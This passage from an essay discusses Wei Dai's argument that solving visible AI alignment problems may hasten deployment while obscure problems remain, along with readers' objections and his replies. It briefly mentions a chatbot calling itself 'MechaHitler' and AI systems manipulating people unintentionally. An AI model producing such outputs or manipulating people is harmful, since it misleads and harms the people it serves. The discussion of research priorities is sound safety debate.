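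Dai therefore thinks that solving a legible problem can do harm, because it removes a reason to delay deployment. Suppose leaders will deploy a powerful system as soon as the problems they can see look solved, and researchers will solve those by 2032 and a hidden problem by 2034. The system would then run for two years with the hidden problem unsolved. If extra work on the visible problems finishes them by 2030, that period grows to four years. If somebody instead makes the hidden problem visible, leaders wait until 2034. Dai concludes that making an obscure problem highly legible is almost as good as solving it. He adds that researchers and funders often can't see the problems that leaders miss either, so few people work on them.

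If he is right, concentrating papers on established threats could do harm even when every paper is useful. The five substitutes for a test would also be worth more than the credit an author gets for them, because they make a threat easier for outsiders to understand.

The most common objection was that leaders don't wait for open problems to be solved before deploying AI. One reader pointed out that about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Others thought that leaders already understand the alignment problem well enough and ignore it because of competition. If deployment dates don't depend on open problems, solving a legible problem doesn't speed up deployment and making a hidden problem legible wouldn't delay it, which weakens both halves of Dai's argument.

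Dai himself raised another objection, which he attributed to Christiano. Some legible problems are steps towards obscure ones, so researchers may need to learn to align today's models before they can align much more capable ones. Dai responded by asking whether still more obscure problems would be safer and more valuable to work on. That doesn't answer the objection for anyone whose chosen problem depends on solving a legible one first.

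Another reader distrusted any argument for avoiding plainly good work because other people might respond badly to it, but thought that progress on legible problems often directly makes the obscure ones worse. Dai was also concerned with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Better safeguards benefit people who use chatbots today, whether or not those safeguards speed up a later deployment.

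Several readers wanted examples. Dai replied with *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list that includes people losing their moral bearings when AI gives them great power, and AI systems manipulating people without anyone intending it. Many of the problems are philosophical, and he admitted feeling somewhat hopeless about explaining them all to the people who matter, even with the greatest plausible effort. He thought AI advisers might eventually help, but only if they became good at philosophy.

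He also suggested persuading decision-makers that there are probably important problems they can't see, so that they don't base a decision only on the ones they can. Researchers would then not have to explain each problem separately. But a company leader who accepted this would still need to know when it was safe to go ahead, and couldn't learn that from a general warning about unseen problems, which would be just as true after ten more years of research.
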